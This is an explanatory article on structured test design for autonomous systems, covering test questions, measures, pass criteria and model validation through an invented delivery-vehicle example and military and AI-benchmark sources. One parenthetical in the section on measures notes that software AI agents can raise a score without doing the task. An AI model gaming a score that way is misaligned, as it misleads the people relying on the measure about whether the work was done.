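# Structured test design for autonomous systems: from the test question to parameters, validated models and test cases

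## What is structured test design, and why do autonomous systems need it?

Structured test design is the work engineers do before testing an autonomous system. They state what they need to find out, turn it into quantities they can record and conditions they can vary, check any simulation they plan to rely on, and choose the cases to run. An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without continuous human control. Examples include delivery vehicles, drones, undersea vessels, and AI programs that carry out tasks by operating other software.

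Designers do this work first because a trial can provide evidence only about the question they built it around. A team that drives a vehicle for a month in dry weather collects plenty of data but no evidence about wet roads.

### An invented example: the pedestrian behind the van

A small self-driving delivery vehicle must stop when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van parked on the street. The example and its numbers are invented. It has five parameters, which are conditions that can differ between trials (statisticians call them "factors"). Each parameter takes a few values, called levels.

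| Parameter | Levels |
|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 20, 30, 40, 50 km/h |
| Distance at which the pedestrian becomes visible | 10, 20, 30, 40 m |
| Pedestrian's walking speed | 0.8, 1.4, 2, 3 m/s |
| Light | day, night |
| Road surface | dry, wet |

That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 256 combinations. If each one took 15 minutes to set up and run on a test track, running them all once would take 64 hours, which is tolerable. But each combination usually needs more than one run, because the same vehicle in the same conditions may stop short on one run and not on the next.

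The combinations also differ greatly in difficulty. At 20 km/h, with the pedestrian visible from 40 m, the vehicle has 7.2 seconds before it reaches her. At 50 km/h and 10 m, it has 0.72 seconds. If hard braking on a dry road reduces speed by 8 m/s every second, the vehicle would need about 12 m to stop from 50 km/h, even if the brakes took full effect the instant she appeared. No braking software could stop the vehicle in time, so a trial with those values can't be used to evaluate the software. It could still help show whether the vehicle should have been driving at 50 km/h past a parked van.

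### From a decision to an analysis

The whole method runs as a chain: decision, test question, test objective, measures, parameters, validated models, test cases, trials, analysis.

Structured test design starts with a decision, such as whether the delivery company should let its vehicle onto streets lined with parked cars. The test question states what the company needs to know to make that decision, for example whether the vehicle stops for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. Test questions come in several kinds, which call for different tests. The answer to a test question can't be measured directly, so the test objective restates the question in measurable terms, such as how often the vehicle stops before touching the pedestrian under the conditions in the table. The objective also names the system under test, meaning the exact version and configuration of the vehicle.

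Engineers use the objective to decide what quantity to record. This quantity is called the measure (statisticians say "response"), and it might be the distance in metres between the bumper and the pedestrian when the vehicle stops. The team also decides in advance which outcomes count as success, and this rule is the pass criterion. The engineers then identify the conditions that might change the measure, and these become the parameters. They choose them from the operating conditions, the set of conditions in which the system has to work, which road-vehicle engineers call the operational design domain.

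The parameters and their ranges determine what a simulation would have to reproduce. Model validation checks whether a model matches reality closely enough for a stated use. It also establishes the model's validity domain, the range of conditions in which the model has proved accurate enough. If the simulated tyres behave like real ones only on dry asphalt, the 128 wet combinations should be tested on a track.

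The team writes the test cases once it knows what it can simulate and what it must drive for real. A scenario describes how a situation unfolds, at any level of detail from general words to exact values. A test case is one scenario with exact parameter values and a rule for judging the outcome. The crew runs the test cases, and each run, in simulation or in the world, is a trial. The team then analyzes the trial records to produce an estimate, and reports it with its uncertainty back to whoever has to make the decision.

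A mistake in one step carries into the later steps, which rarely correct it. If nobody listed rain as a parameter, a thousand extra trials in dry weather will not show how the vehicle handles rain. If the company's real question was whether its vehicle does better than its human drivers, it cannot find out from the 256 combinations, because no human drove any of them.

Real projects do return to earlier steps. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises US military testers to begin with large batches of cheap trials on single components, mostly in simulation, and to use the results to pick a few conditions for slow, expensive, realistic trials. When the two sets of results disagree, the cause is usually a flaw in the assumptions or models behind the cheap trials, so the team corrects the model and repeats the process. The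 order of the steps therefore reflects how they depend on each other more than when they happen. The guidebook's eight planning steps follow roughly the same order, from the concerns of the people who will use the results to the analysis of the data. The plan for processing the data comes before the table of test cases, because a team should know how it will use a result before paying for the test.

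### Where the method comes from

The statistical core of structured test design is much older than autonomous systems. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician, developed it in the 1920s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station, and set it out in his book *The Design of Experiments* (1935). A field trial of fertilisers took a whole season, and the soil differed from plot to plot. Fisher varied several conditions at once in a planned pattern and assigned treatments to plots at random, which let him separate the effect of each treatment from the others and from chance differences in the soil. Choosing trials so that the effects of parameters can be separated and estimated is still called design of experiments.

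Military testers were late to adopt design of experiments. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the Pentagon had no standard methodology for testing its systems until about 2010. The change began with the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees trials of major US military systems under realistic conditions. In February 2009, its staff met representatives of the services' test agencies and two experts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The resulting agreement, DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2009), endorsed the method but warned that it would not necessarily make adequate testing cheaper.

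The director then issued DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE) in Operational Test* (2010), a two-page memorandum to the heads of the test agencies. He defined a designed experiment as a test "planned specifically to determine the effect of a factor or several factors" on one or more measured responses. Before approving a test plan, he wanted to see its goal, its quantitative measures, the factors that affect them and a method for varying those factors. He also wanted figures for statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Operators and engineers were to agree on the questions, factors and levels at the start. A later DOT&E checklist keeps nearly the same order, and so do the middle links of the chain.

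DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013) reported that every operational test agency had adopted the method "to varying degrees" by June 2013. The director addressed the memorandum to the commander of the Navy's test force, whom he suspected of misunderstanding the method's purpose. A team can fill in every heading of a test plan without thinking hard about any of them, and the director had already asked in 2010 for substance rather than a "cookbook".

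Autonomy became a separate subject in this field a little later. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing, which is testing done while a system is still being built, held workshops on autonomous systems in 2015, 2019 and 2022, according to *Autonomous Systems* from the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses). The first workshop aimed to identify the difficulties, and the later two aimed to collect lessons and good practice. The office planned a guidebook for 2024 and published it in September 2025.

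It also promised to revise the guidebook fairly often, but no revised edition appears to have followed. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries up to April 2026 and lists no revision, but it also omits the September 2025 edition, so the lack of an entry is weak evidence. The issuing office's page, the Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation*, also lists no new updates.

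Road-vehicle engineers were meanwhile working on the same problem by describing traffic situations as scenarios and then varying them. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, a wide survey by Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, includes two of their papers. In one, Koopman and Wagner named five obstacles to testing self-driving vehicles, including the driver's absence from the control loop, complex requirements, and algorithms that learn from examples. In the other, Beglerovic, Metzner and Horn added the variation of scenarios and parameters and the problem of selecting among them. These obstacles closely match the Pentagon's list, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from autonomy itself than from anything peculiar to war or traffic.

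### What changes when the operator leaves

Engineers testing an ordinary van measure its stopping distance on dry and wet roads. They do not test the driver, because a licensing examiner does that separately. In traditional systems, as the Department of Defense describes them, the human observes the conditions and adjusts the machine to reach the objective safely. An autonomous system has to do the human's job as well as the machine's, so testers have to examine both.

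The guidebook divides the work a human operator would otherwise do into a loop of four steps, observe, orient, decide and act, which began as a model of military decision-making. In the invented example, the vehicle's sensors detect movement at the edge of the van (observe). Its software classifies the movement as a pedestrian and predicts her path (orient), then chooses braking over steering (decide), and the brakes and tyres slow the vehicle (act). A delay or miscalibration in one step can grow in the next, and components that each pass their own tests can still fail together. Recording only whether the vehicle stopped therefore gives testers little information about the cause. One vehicle may stop too late because its camera is slow at night and another because its tyres slide in the wet, and these problems need different repairs.

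The number of possible conditions is another difficulty. The Department of Defense guidebook lists ten factors for weather alone, including humidity, wind and the angle of the sun, in addition to terrain, bystanders, adversaries and friendly forces. It puts the possible combinations at "billions to trillions". That figure is best taken as a warning about scale, because the guidebook doesn't show how it was derived and any total depends on how finely each parameter is divided. Even so, adding only 22 yes-or-no parameters to the five in the invented example would increase the number of combinations from 256 to more than a billion.

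The guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and examine trillions of scenarios. It also notes that methods covering so many cases rely on simplifying assumptions that reduce accuracy, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many cases. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions or combinations that the test cases include, so it depends on what someone chose to put in the set. Running all 256 combinations would cover the table completely but give no information about snow, because the table doesn't include it.

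Large numbers would matter less if test results carried over reliably from one condition to another, as they mostly do for brakes. An engineer who has measured stopping distances at 30 and 50 km/h can use physics to calculate the distance at 40. Components that learn from data may have no such underlying model. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that is meant to recognise stop signs but has learned to react to a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Such a component could pass every trial with a real stop sign and then stop the vehicle in front of a red awning. This is also a problem for the 2010 approach, which relied on experienced operators to name the factors that matter. Operators know what causes trouble for people, and they might not name red awnings because human drivers don't mistake them for stop signs.

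A human operator can also handle surprises, including ones that no tester thought of. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for buildings and other fixed targets. Aircrews who needed to hit moving vehicles worked out techniques for doing it with the same weapon. With an autonomous system, testers will probably have to prove that a new use works. Responsibility for safety also shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester, and participants in the 2022 workshop rated safety the most critical challenge. But the Department of Defense points out that in missile defence, the time to respond can be so short that the operator either trusts the machine blindly or refuses to trust it, and adds no real judgement in either case.

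Even a good test result can go out of date, because developers may update the software weekly or daily and some systems keep learning after delivery. In one of the guidebook's examples, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may or may not be appropriate when it next reaches a brown field.

This is a strong argument against testing by habit or by accumulated mileage, because a team that can test only a small fraction of the possible conditions should have a reason for choosing that fraction. It is harder to show that structured design produces safer systems. Araujo and colleagues selected 195 studies of testing methods for robots and autonomous systems from 10,735 search results. Many of the studies did not rigorously measure how well the proposed method worked, and there was very little evidence of use in industry. The review dates from 2022 and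 covers many techniques besides designed experiments, so it doesn't count against structured design in particular. Still, the case for structured design rests more on argument than on a record of results, and the Department of Defense does not claim that its recommended methods are enough to guarantee success.

Problems often start before anyone plans a trial, when people write down what the system should do. They can specify its power supply or radio fairly well, but requirements for its behaviour have to cover situations that nobody can foresee in detail. The guidebook describes engineers trying to specify that a robot arm should avoid objects in its workspace while it grasps a tool. If they go into detail, they may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other because the tool is an object. If they remove everything that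 looks untestable, they are left with only a general aim, which gives testers nothing definite to test against.

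## How does the test question limit what the results can show?

Even a specific aim, such as stopping for pedestrians, can lead to several test questions with different correct answers. Suppose the invented delivery vehicle fails to stop in 20% of its encounters with pedestrians on wet nights and 0.5% in all other conditions, and that 2% of its encounters happen on wet nights. Three teams each test it correctly.

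One team samples encounters in the proportions in which they occur on the street. Another runs equal numbers of trials on dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights. Chance variation aside, they get these results:

| Condition | Failure rate | Share of encounters in use | Share of trials in the balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet night | 20% | 2% | 25% |
| All other conditions | 0.5% | 98% | 75% |
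| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.89%** | **5.4%** |

The street figure is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.5%, and the balanced figure is the unweighted average of 20%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The remaining team tries to make the vehicle fail. It soon tries a wet night, sees a failure and reports that the vehicle can fail, but not how often.

A company with a 1% limit would approve the vehicle at 0.89% and reject it at 5.4%. The rate on the street won't be 5.4%, because it rains at night far less often there than in the balanced test. But the balanced test is much better for studying wet-night failures, because it produces about 50 of them in 1,000 trials, compared with about four in 1,000 encounters sampled from the street.

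The balanced team can also calculate the street figure by weighting the rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs. It has to get those frequencies from weather records and delivery logs, because its own trials don't measure how often it rains. In a rainier city, where wet nights made up 10% of encounters, the same calculation would give 2.45%. But someone who knows only the overall rate of 0.89% can't work out that 45% of the failures happen on wet nights, or that keeping the vehicle in the depot on those nights would cut the rate to 0.5%.

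### The parts of a complete question

A complete test question specifies the system version, the task, the population of conditions, the measure, the comparison and the decision. Drug regulators use a similar list. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the FDA's edition of an international guideline, advises companies to define the treatment and its alternative, the patients, the variable recorded for each patient and the summary figure before they design a trial. Together these form an "estimand", an exact description of the quantity the trial should estimate. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts the estimand to AI, using a metric, a population, a way of acquiring data and a way of combining the scores.

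For the delivery company, a complete question might be: "Over a year on our current routes, does the vehicle with software version 4.2 hit pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans less often than our human drivers do, so that we can decide whether to replace the drivers?" If any part is missing, no amount of data can answer the question.

Without the version, nobody knows which vehicle the result describes. The version is easy to get wrong with software, because one product name can cover many configurations. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring AI systems used in business, divides a system into eight components and treats it as unidentified until testers have fixed all eight. Evidence about a design or a component also may not hold for the finished product. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites sellers of legal research tools who advertised their products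 as free of hallucinations (invented information) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

If the test question describes the task only as "handling pedestrians", a team might test stopping, steering around people or slowing down near parked vans, and a good result on one of these is no evidence about the others. If the question doesn't specify the population of conditions, the team has no basis for choosing between 0.89% and 5.4%.

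The measure needs careful definition because events during a trial can change what a measurement means. The FDA calls these intercurrent events, and its usual example is a patient who takes extra medication. In vehicle testing, the obvious case is a safety driver who brakes before the vehicle does. Suppose that in 100 trials the vehicle stops by itself 88 times, touches the dummy pedestrian twice, and the safety driver steps in ten times. Following the FDA's options, the team could count only contact, regardless of who braked, and report a failure rate of 2%. It could count every intervention as a failure and report 12%. Or it could try to estimate what the vehicle would have done without the driver, which would give a rate between 2% and 12%, depending on assumptions about the ten interrupted trials. A company that plans to remove the safety driver needs this last figure, which is also the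 hardest to estimate.

Without a comparison, the company can't say whether 0.89% is good, because human drivers on the same streets might fail more or less often.

The decision determines which answer is useful. If the company can only approve or reject the vehicle for all conditions, it needs the overall rate. If it can also ban the vehicle from wet nights, it needs separate rates for wet nights and for all other conditions. The decision also determines how precise the answer has to be. If the limit is 1%, an estimate of between 0.2% and 3% doesn't show whether the rate is within the limit.

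### Six kinds of question

DOT&E's *Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques* notes that a complex system often needs several test designs. Lists of test goals differ. Ortiz's *STAT Planning Tool* (2015) gives US military test planners four: describing performance across conditions, finding which parameters matter, finding the best settings, and comparing performance with a baseline, standard or goal. For autonomous systems, it helps to separate six kinds of test question, because each needs a different way of choosing cases.

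**Does it meet a threshold?** The team should sample cases from the population to which the threshold applies, with weights it has fixed in advance. Ortiz's worked example is a laser device that protects aircraft by breaking a missile's optical lock. It must succeed with a probability of at least 0.7 against individual threats, and there are ten types of threat. If it succeeded with a probability of 0.8 against nine types and 0.3 against the tenth, its average would be 0.75, and a team that tested only the average would pass a device that fails the requirement. Ortiz plans a separate analysis for each type. A pass shows that the system meets the threshold in the population the team sampled, but not that it does so in every part of that population, or by how much it would miss in another one. (The rule for passing needs its own design work.)

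**How does performance vary with conditions?** The team deliberately spreads its test cases across the conditions and gives rare ones far more trials than they would get on the street. It can then conclude which parameters change the outcome, and by how much, within the ranges it tested. The team can't estimate how often an outcome would occur in use without outside data on how often each condition occurs, and it has no evidence about conditions beyond the tested ranges.

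**Is version B better than version A?** Both versions should face the same cases, because otherwise a difference in their results might come from the weather. The answer can also depend on how the cases are weighted. Suppose an updated version of the invented vehicle fails in 8% of wet-night encounters and 1% of all others. In the balanced test it fails 2.75% of the time, about half as often as the old version, but on the street it fails more often, at 1.14% compared with 0.89%.

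Binette and Reiter call such a wrong ranking a rank reversal, and they produced one with a standard evaluation method. They trained a simple linear formula and a decision tree to predict house prices in 20,640 areas of California. The tree was much better, with a typical error of about $74,000 against $200,000. They then drew 2,000 areas at random, judged each model by how well it predicted each sampled area from the rest, and repeated this 50,000 times. The estimated errors were almost exactly right on average, but the worse model came out ahead in about 75% of the repetitions. This can happen only if a minority of samples gave the linear formula enormous errors. Those samples probably included a few unusual areas that the others missed, much as a short test of the delivery vehicle might miss wet nights.

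Comparing only averages can also hide changes in individual cases. If half the cases improve and half get worse by the same amount, the average stays the same. In data Reynolds cites, adding irrelevant text to benchmark questions typically changed the overall score by less than one percentage point, but changed scores on individual questions by nearly seven points on average. Even a clear win for version B shows only that it is better than version A, which may itself perform poorly.

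**Can it be made to fail?** Testers choose the hardest cases they can think of and use each result to pick the next. One well-documented failure is enough to answer the question, provided the vehicle could have stopped in that case. AI developers call this red-teaming, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes it as adversarial rather than representative of a population. If testers make the vehicle fail in 40 of 100 attempts, a team better at finding weak points would get a higher number from the same vehicle. If they find no failures, they can conclude only that a search of that kind and length found none.

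**How often will it fail in use?** The team needs a random sample of real encounters, or trials in each condition and reliable figures for how often each condition occurs. Test drives scheduled in office hours are not a random sample, because they leave out night driving. The result is a failure rate for one version in one place over one period, and it doesn't carry over to a rainier city or the next software update without further evidence. When failures are rare, estimating the rate takes a great many trials.

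**Does the model match reality?** The team runs the same cases in the simulation and on the track, spread over the whole range in which it plans to rely on the simulation, and compares the outcomes. The comparison can show that the model is accurate enough for a stated use within that range, but not that the vehicle is safe, because the outcomes would also match if the simulated and real vehicles both failed on 20% of wet nights.

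Teams often make mistakes when they combine the answers to two questions. According to Reynolds, two well-supported findings don't automatically support a conclusion that needs both, because the system, population or conditions may differ between them. For example, if a team has checked its simulation against track trials only on dry roads, a perfect score on simulated wet roads is no reason to expect the real vehicle to stop in the rain.

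### The error of the third kind

In statistics, an error of the first kind is concluding that an effect exists when it doesn't, and an error of the second kind is missing an effect that does exist. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third kind, which he defined as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He took most of his examples from his own experience.

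In one of them, an engineer brought a statistician 19 particle sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7. He explained that his method couldn't detect anything smaller than 0.7 and asked how to estimate the average and spread of all the particles. The statistician was busy and gave him a paper on samples with a missing lower end, which correctly answered his question. But the engineer had in effect chosen the 19 sizes himself, so they weren't a sample of particles. He had let the material settle in a liquid and calculated, at a series of times, what percentage of it was larger than a diameter determined by the time. His real measurements were the percentages. The engineer discovered the mistake only because one of his calculations fell far outside a table in the paper. With less conspicuous numbers, he might have finished the job and reported the result.

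In another example, a geneticist wanted to compare the mutations caused by neutrons with those caused by gamma rays. Gamma rays made up about 7% of the dose from his neutron source, so he reduced the recorded dose by 7%. He forgot that the gamma rays had also caused some of the mutations he counted. The statistician tested the difference between the two sets of numbers correctly, but one set didn't measure the effect of neutrons alone.

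Kimball blamed poor communication. In his view, researchers leave out details because they think the statistician won't understand them, and statisticians don't ask. He had only four examples and no figures on how common the error was. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* puts more of the blame on statisticians, for replacing the researcher's question with one that is easier to handle mathematically. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI programs that analyse data can do the same thing, which it calls target substitution. If asked whether a treatment reduces deaths, such a program may build a model that predicts deaths and report the treatment's weight in it. That weight can look like an answer, but it doesn't show the treatment's effect on deaths.

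Schwartz and Carpenter found a version of the error in public health that is easy to repeat with vehicles. Researchers studied why some people in a population become homeless and others don't, when the question was why homelessness differs between places or periods. The causes may be different. Similarly, a team could establish that darkness and rain explain why the delivery vehicle fails in one encounter and not in another. But if the company wanted to know why failures doubled after an update, the answer might be a software change that affected every encounter, which the team's study wouldn't reveal.

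More data doesn't correct an error of the third kind. If the company needs the failure rate in use, a balanced test a hundred times larger will only give a more precise estimate of the 5.4% failure rate. Significance's *Deluded data science* repeats the statistician John Tukey's remark that an approximate answer to the right question is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one. Hand, also a statistician, writes that he has never been entirely convinced by it. His doubt is reasonable, because an answer to the right question can be too vague to use. Ten street encounters without a failure are relevant to the rate in use but can't distinguish a rate of 0.89% from one of 5.4%. The FDA addresses both concerns by advising companies to start from the question, not from whatever data is easiest to collect, and to check that they can estimate a quantity reliably before they settle on it.

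### Does the test measure what its name claims?

A team can also choose the right question and then build a test that measures something else. Such a test has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Suppose the delivery company runs all its trials of "night-time safety" under a bright street lamp. The results might be accurate and repeatable, but they would mostly show how the vehicle drives under street lamps.

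The best evidence on how often this goes wrong comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to score AI models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and an AI model screened out all but 522 of those. From these, 29 experts selected 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

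Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Test items were often poorly chosen, and 12.3% of the papers relied entirely on readily available data. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of using such data with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score wouldn't predict how a model copes with larger numbers.

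The review mostly measured what authors reported. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper offers no proof, so the 53.4% figure doesn't mean the rest are bad tests. On 46 papers that two experts reviewed, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample stops in 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

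In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings, and looked at which ones ranked the models alike. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other, but often this didn't happen. In a subset of benchmarks covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared format (multiple choice, for example) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

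Their clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues say they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could make many benchmarks resemble each other. They add that "bias" may cover several separate things, in which case we should expect valid tests to agree only weakly. Even so, a developer who reports only BBQ accuracy as evidence of low bias may mostly be reporting that its model reasons well.

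### When nobody knows what to ask

All this assumes that someone can write down the right question in advance. With a new autonomous system that may be impossible, because nobody yet knows how it behaves. The delivery company is unlikely to ask about wet nights if it has no reason to suspect they matter, and if the team settles on a question too early, it may miss the real problem.

The usual response is to explore first. In exploratory testing, the team tries many conditions to find a question worth asking. It then moves to confirmatory testing, where it writes down one question and answers it with new trials. The military guidance follows this order. DOT&E asks for screening experiments to find the parameters that matter before the main operational trials, and Ortiz recommends using about a quarter of the available trials in the first round. In his laser example, seven parameters produce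 13,500 combinations. He starts with about 740 trials to find out which parameters matter, then uses the results to decide where to add more.

The team needs new trials for the confirmatory stage because exploration overstates the failure rates of the conditions that look worst. Suppose a vehicle fails 5% of the time in each of 200 conditions. If the team runs ten trials in each, about two conditions will show three or more failures just by chance. If the team singles out those two, it will report failure rates of at least 30% where the true rate is 5%. Reynolds describes the same inflation in AI benchmarks and how to remedy it by using half of the trials to pick the worst cases and the other half to measure them.

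Labelling results as exploratory therefore helps readers use them correctly. "Three failures in ten on wet nights" justifies more wet-night trials, but the company shouldn't quote it as a failure rate. If the vehicle hit the dummy even once during exploration, though, it can hit a pedestrian, whatever later trials show about how often.

This answers only part of the objection. Exploration can reveal a problem only if the team thought to vary the relevant conditions and record the relevant measures. It also takes time, and the developer may change the software before the confirmatory trials begin. The team then has to either freeze one version until testing ends or repeat some of the exploration on the new version.

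## How does a question become measures and pass criteria?

Whatever kind of question the delivery company asks, its team needs measures and a pass criterion to answer it.

The Department of Defense guidebook starts from the mission. The team works out which decisions the machine must make to carry it out, what information it needs to make them, how to judge whether a decision was effective, and under what conditions the machine will make it. The invented delivery vehicle's mission is to deliver parcels without hurting anyone. One of its tasks is to drive along streets lined with parked vans, which requires at least four decisions.

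| Decision | What the vehicle needs to know | What the team can record |
|---|---|---|
| How fast to pass the van | How far ahead it can see, how well the road grips | Speed when the pedestrian comes into view (km/h) |
| Whether something is about to enter its path | What the object is, where it is, how it is moving | Time from first view to correct classification (s), error in estimated position (m) |
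| Whether to brake, and how hard | Distance to the pedestrian, grip | Delay before braking (s), deceleration (m/s²), gap left after stopping (m) |
| When to drive on | Whether she has left the path | Her distance from the path when the vehicle moves off (m) |

The middle column can reveal problems that the final outcome does not show. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, IDA, 2018) distinguishes between a machine with wrong information and one with too little. Its example is a vehicle that judges grip only from the feedback of its drive wheels. The vehicle might brake much better on ice if it also had the temperature, the recent weather or a database of road surfaces. The information it does have is correct, so checking that information for errors would not reveal the gap. Such gaps are worth looking for early because fixing them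 may mean adding a sensor.

### When the way of doing a task matters

People leave a lot out of instructions because other people can usually fill in the rest. A human driver knows without being told that she shouldn't brake as hard as possible beside every parked van. A vehicle that braked like that might never hit a pedestrian, but cyclists would run into the back of it. The Department of Defense similarly says that reaching the right end state may not be enough for a military machine, because how it gets there affects allies, teammates, bystanders and commanders.

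The same guidebook also advises teams to specify what a system should do, not how, unless the "how" is clearly a requirement too. Teams can follow both pieces of advice by adding a rule about how the system acts only when they can say whom the rule protects. For example, a limit on hard braking when the road is clear protects the cyclists. A rule that the vehicle must always brake and never steer might protect nobody and would rule out some good solutions.

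### What makes a measure usable

*Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* (Middleton, 2021), a report from a US defence test centre, lists eight traits of a good measure. Four of them matter most here. A relevant measure provides an important fact about the capability; brake temperature, for example, mostly doesn't. A specific measure covers only one capability. A single "safety score" that combined braking distance and smoothness could stay the same while one got worse and the other improved. A repeatable measure gives the same information every time, so a laser reading of the gap is better than an observer's impression of a "comfortable" stop. A traceable measure determines whether the system meets an actual requirement. A good measure should also be clear, precise, easy to obtain and usable for similar systems.

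Middleton's main example is an imaginary combat vehicle that has to keep formation with crewed vehicles. He requires it to stay 400 to 800 m to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle and 600 to 1,200 m from it lengthwise, to start moving within 10 seconds of that vehicle doing so, and to report the reason whenever it is out of position. A weak requirement would be only that it hold its assigned position for 95% of manoeuvres.

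Middleton would record the actual spacing in metres throughout the mission, together with the vehicle's estimate of the spacing and any safety warnings. He rejects the more obvious measure, the percentage of the mission that the vehicle spends in position, because it doesn't show how far out of position the vehicle was, or why. If the vehicle's estimate is wrong, the developers should work on perception. If the estimate is right and the vehicle left formation to avoid a real obstacle, it may have behaved correctly.

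The team can still calculate the percentage from these recordings, which keep the distances that a percentage alone would lose. It has to decide before the trials how to summarise the recordings, for example by the greatest distance out of position, so that it can't pick whichever summary looks best afterwards.

Even a precise measure may be a poor stand-in for the mission. The combat vehicle is there to jam enemy weapons, and it could hold perfect formation in a place where jamming does little good. Middleton therefore adds a measure of effectiveness, the distance between the vehicle's position and the best position for jamming. (AI agents that act through software can exploit the same kind of gap, by raising a score without doing the task.)

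### Metres or pass and fail?

Stopping 3 m short of the pedestrian and stopping 10 cm short both count as passes, although the second is much more worrying. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA paper, recommends continuous measures where possible because they make effects easier to detect.

Recording the gap in metres, rather than only pass or fail, can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the gap varies from trial to trial along a bell curve of known width, and a software update slightly shifts its average. If the pass mark is set so that half the trials pass, a team that records only pass or fail needs about 1.6 times as many trials to detect the shift as a team that records the distance. If 95% of trials pass, it needs about 4.5 times as many.

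That calculation assumes that failures are the low end of the same curve, which isn't always true. Suppose one version of the vehicle always stops 2 m short, while another stops 5 m short in 98 trials out of 100 and hits the dummy in the other two because it never detected the dummy. The second version has the better average gap, at 4.9 m, but is more dangerous. So the team should record the gap in metres and also count contacts. It should record the speed of each contact, since a gap of zero doesn't distinguish a nudge from a fatal collision.

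### Judging decisions that have no established measure

Braking can be measured in metres and seconds. For perceiving, reasoning, deciding, planning and coordinating, Middleton writes that there are no historical measures of system performance, only measures developed for people. He proposes writing the requirement so precisely that the measure follows from it. For example, he replaces a weak requirement for "adequate" jamming of "priority" threats with rules that include a minimum of four threats at once, a ranked table of threats, and precedence for any threat that already has friendly forces within range.

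This makes the requirement testable, but it moves much of the judgement from the machine to whoever wrote the table. A trial can then show that the machine follows the ranking, but not that the ranking is a good one.

Porter and colleagues define a decision as appropriate if it advances the full set of goals relevant to the mission. They suggest looking first at how we certify people to make the same decision, and then at what that certification takes for granted. A sixteen-year-old's driving test can be short because the examiner already has good reason to trust her eyesight, her coordination and her wish to stay alive. Nobody can assume any of this about a self-driving car, so passing the same test would show much less about it. The human test is useful for identifying the skills it leaves out, because testers have to examine those explicitly in the machine.

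For decisions about goals, Porter and colleagues recommend measuring progress on the way to the final result. In American football, the yards gained on each play are a better measure of the choice of play than the final score, because so much else affects the score. Similarly, when the delivery vehicle chooses its speed beside a parked van, a reckless choice and a careful one both end with a delivered parcel on most days, because nobody steps out. The team learns more by recording the speed at every van than by waiting for accidents. Porter and colleagues knew of no concerted effort in the Defense Department to develop such measures, so this was more a research proposal than an established practice.

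They also suggest asking experts to review the reasons for a decision. Instructors who certify people in military tactics already ask students to explain questionable choices, because sound reasoning is a better sign than the choice itself that a student will cope with a different situation. Reviewing a machine's reasons requires access to whatever produced the decision, because an explanation the machine generates afterwards might sound sensible but have little to do with the real cause.

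Sparrow and colleagues want testers to record the machine's internal states for a related reason, to find out which stage went wrong. Their example is an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. The software might have classified her as a harmless object such as a plastic bag, which would be a fault of perception. It might have predicted she would be out of the way in time, which would be a fault of reasoning. Or it might have identified the danger correctly and left the response to the safety driver, because the designers had accepted that trade-off to avoid constant false alarms. They wrote before investigators had finished and offered these only as possibilities.

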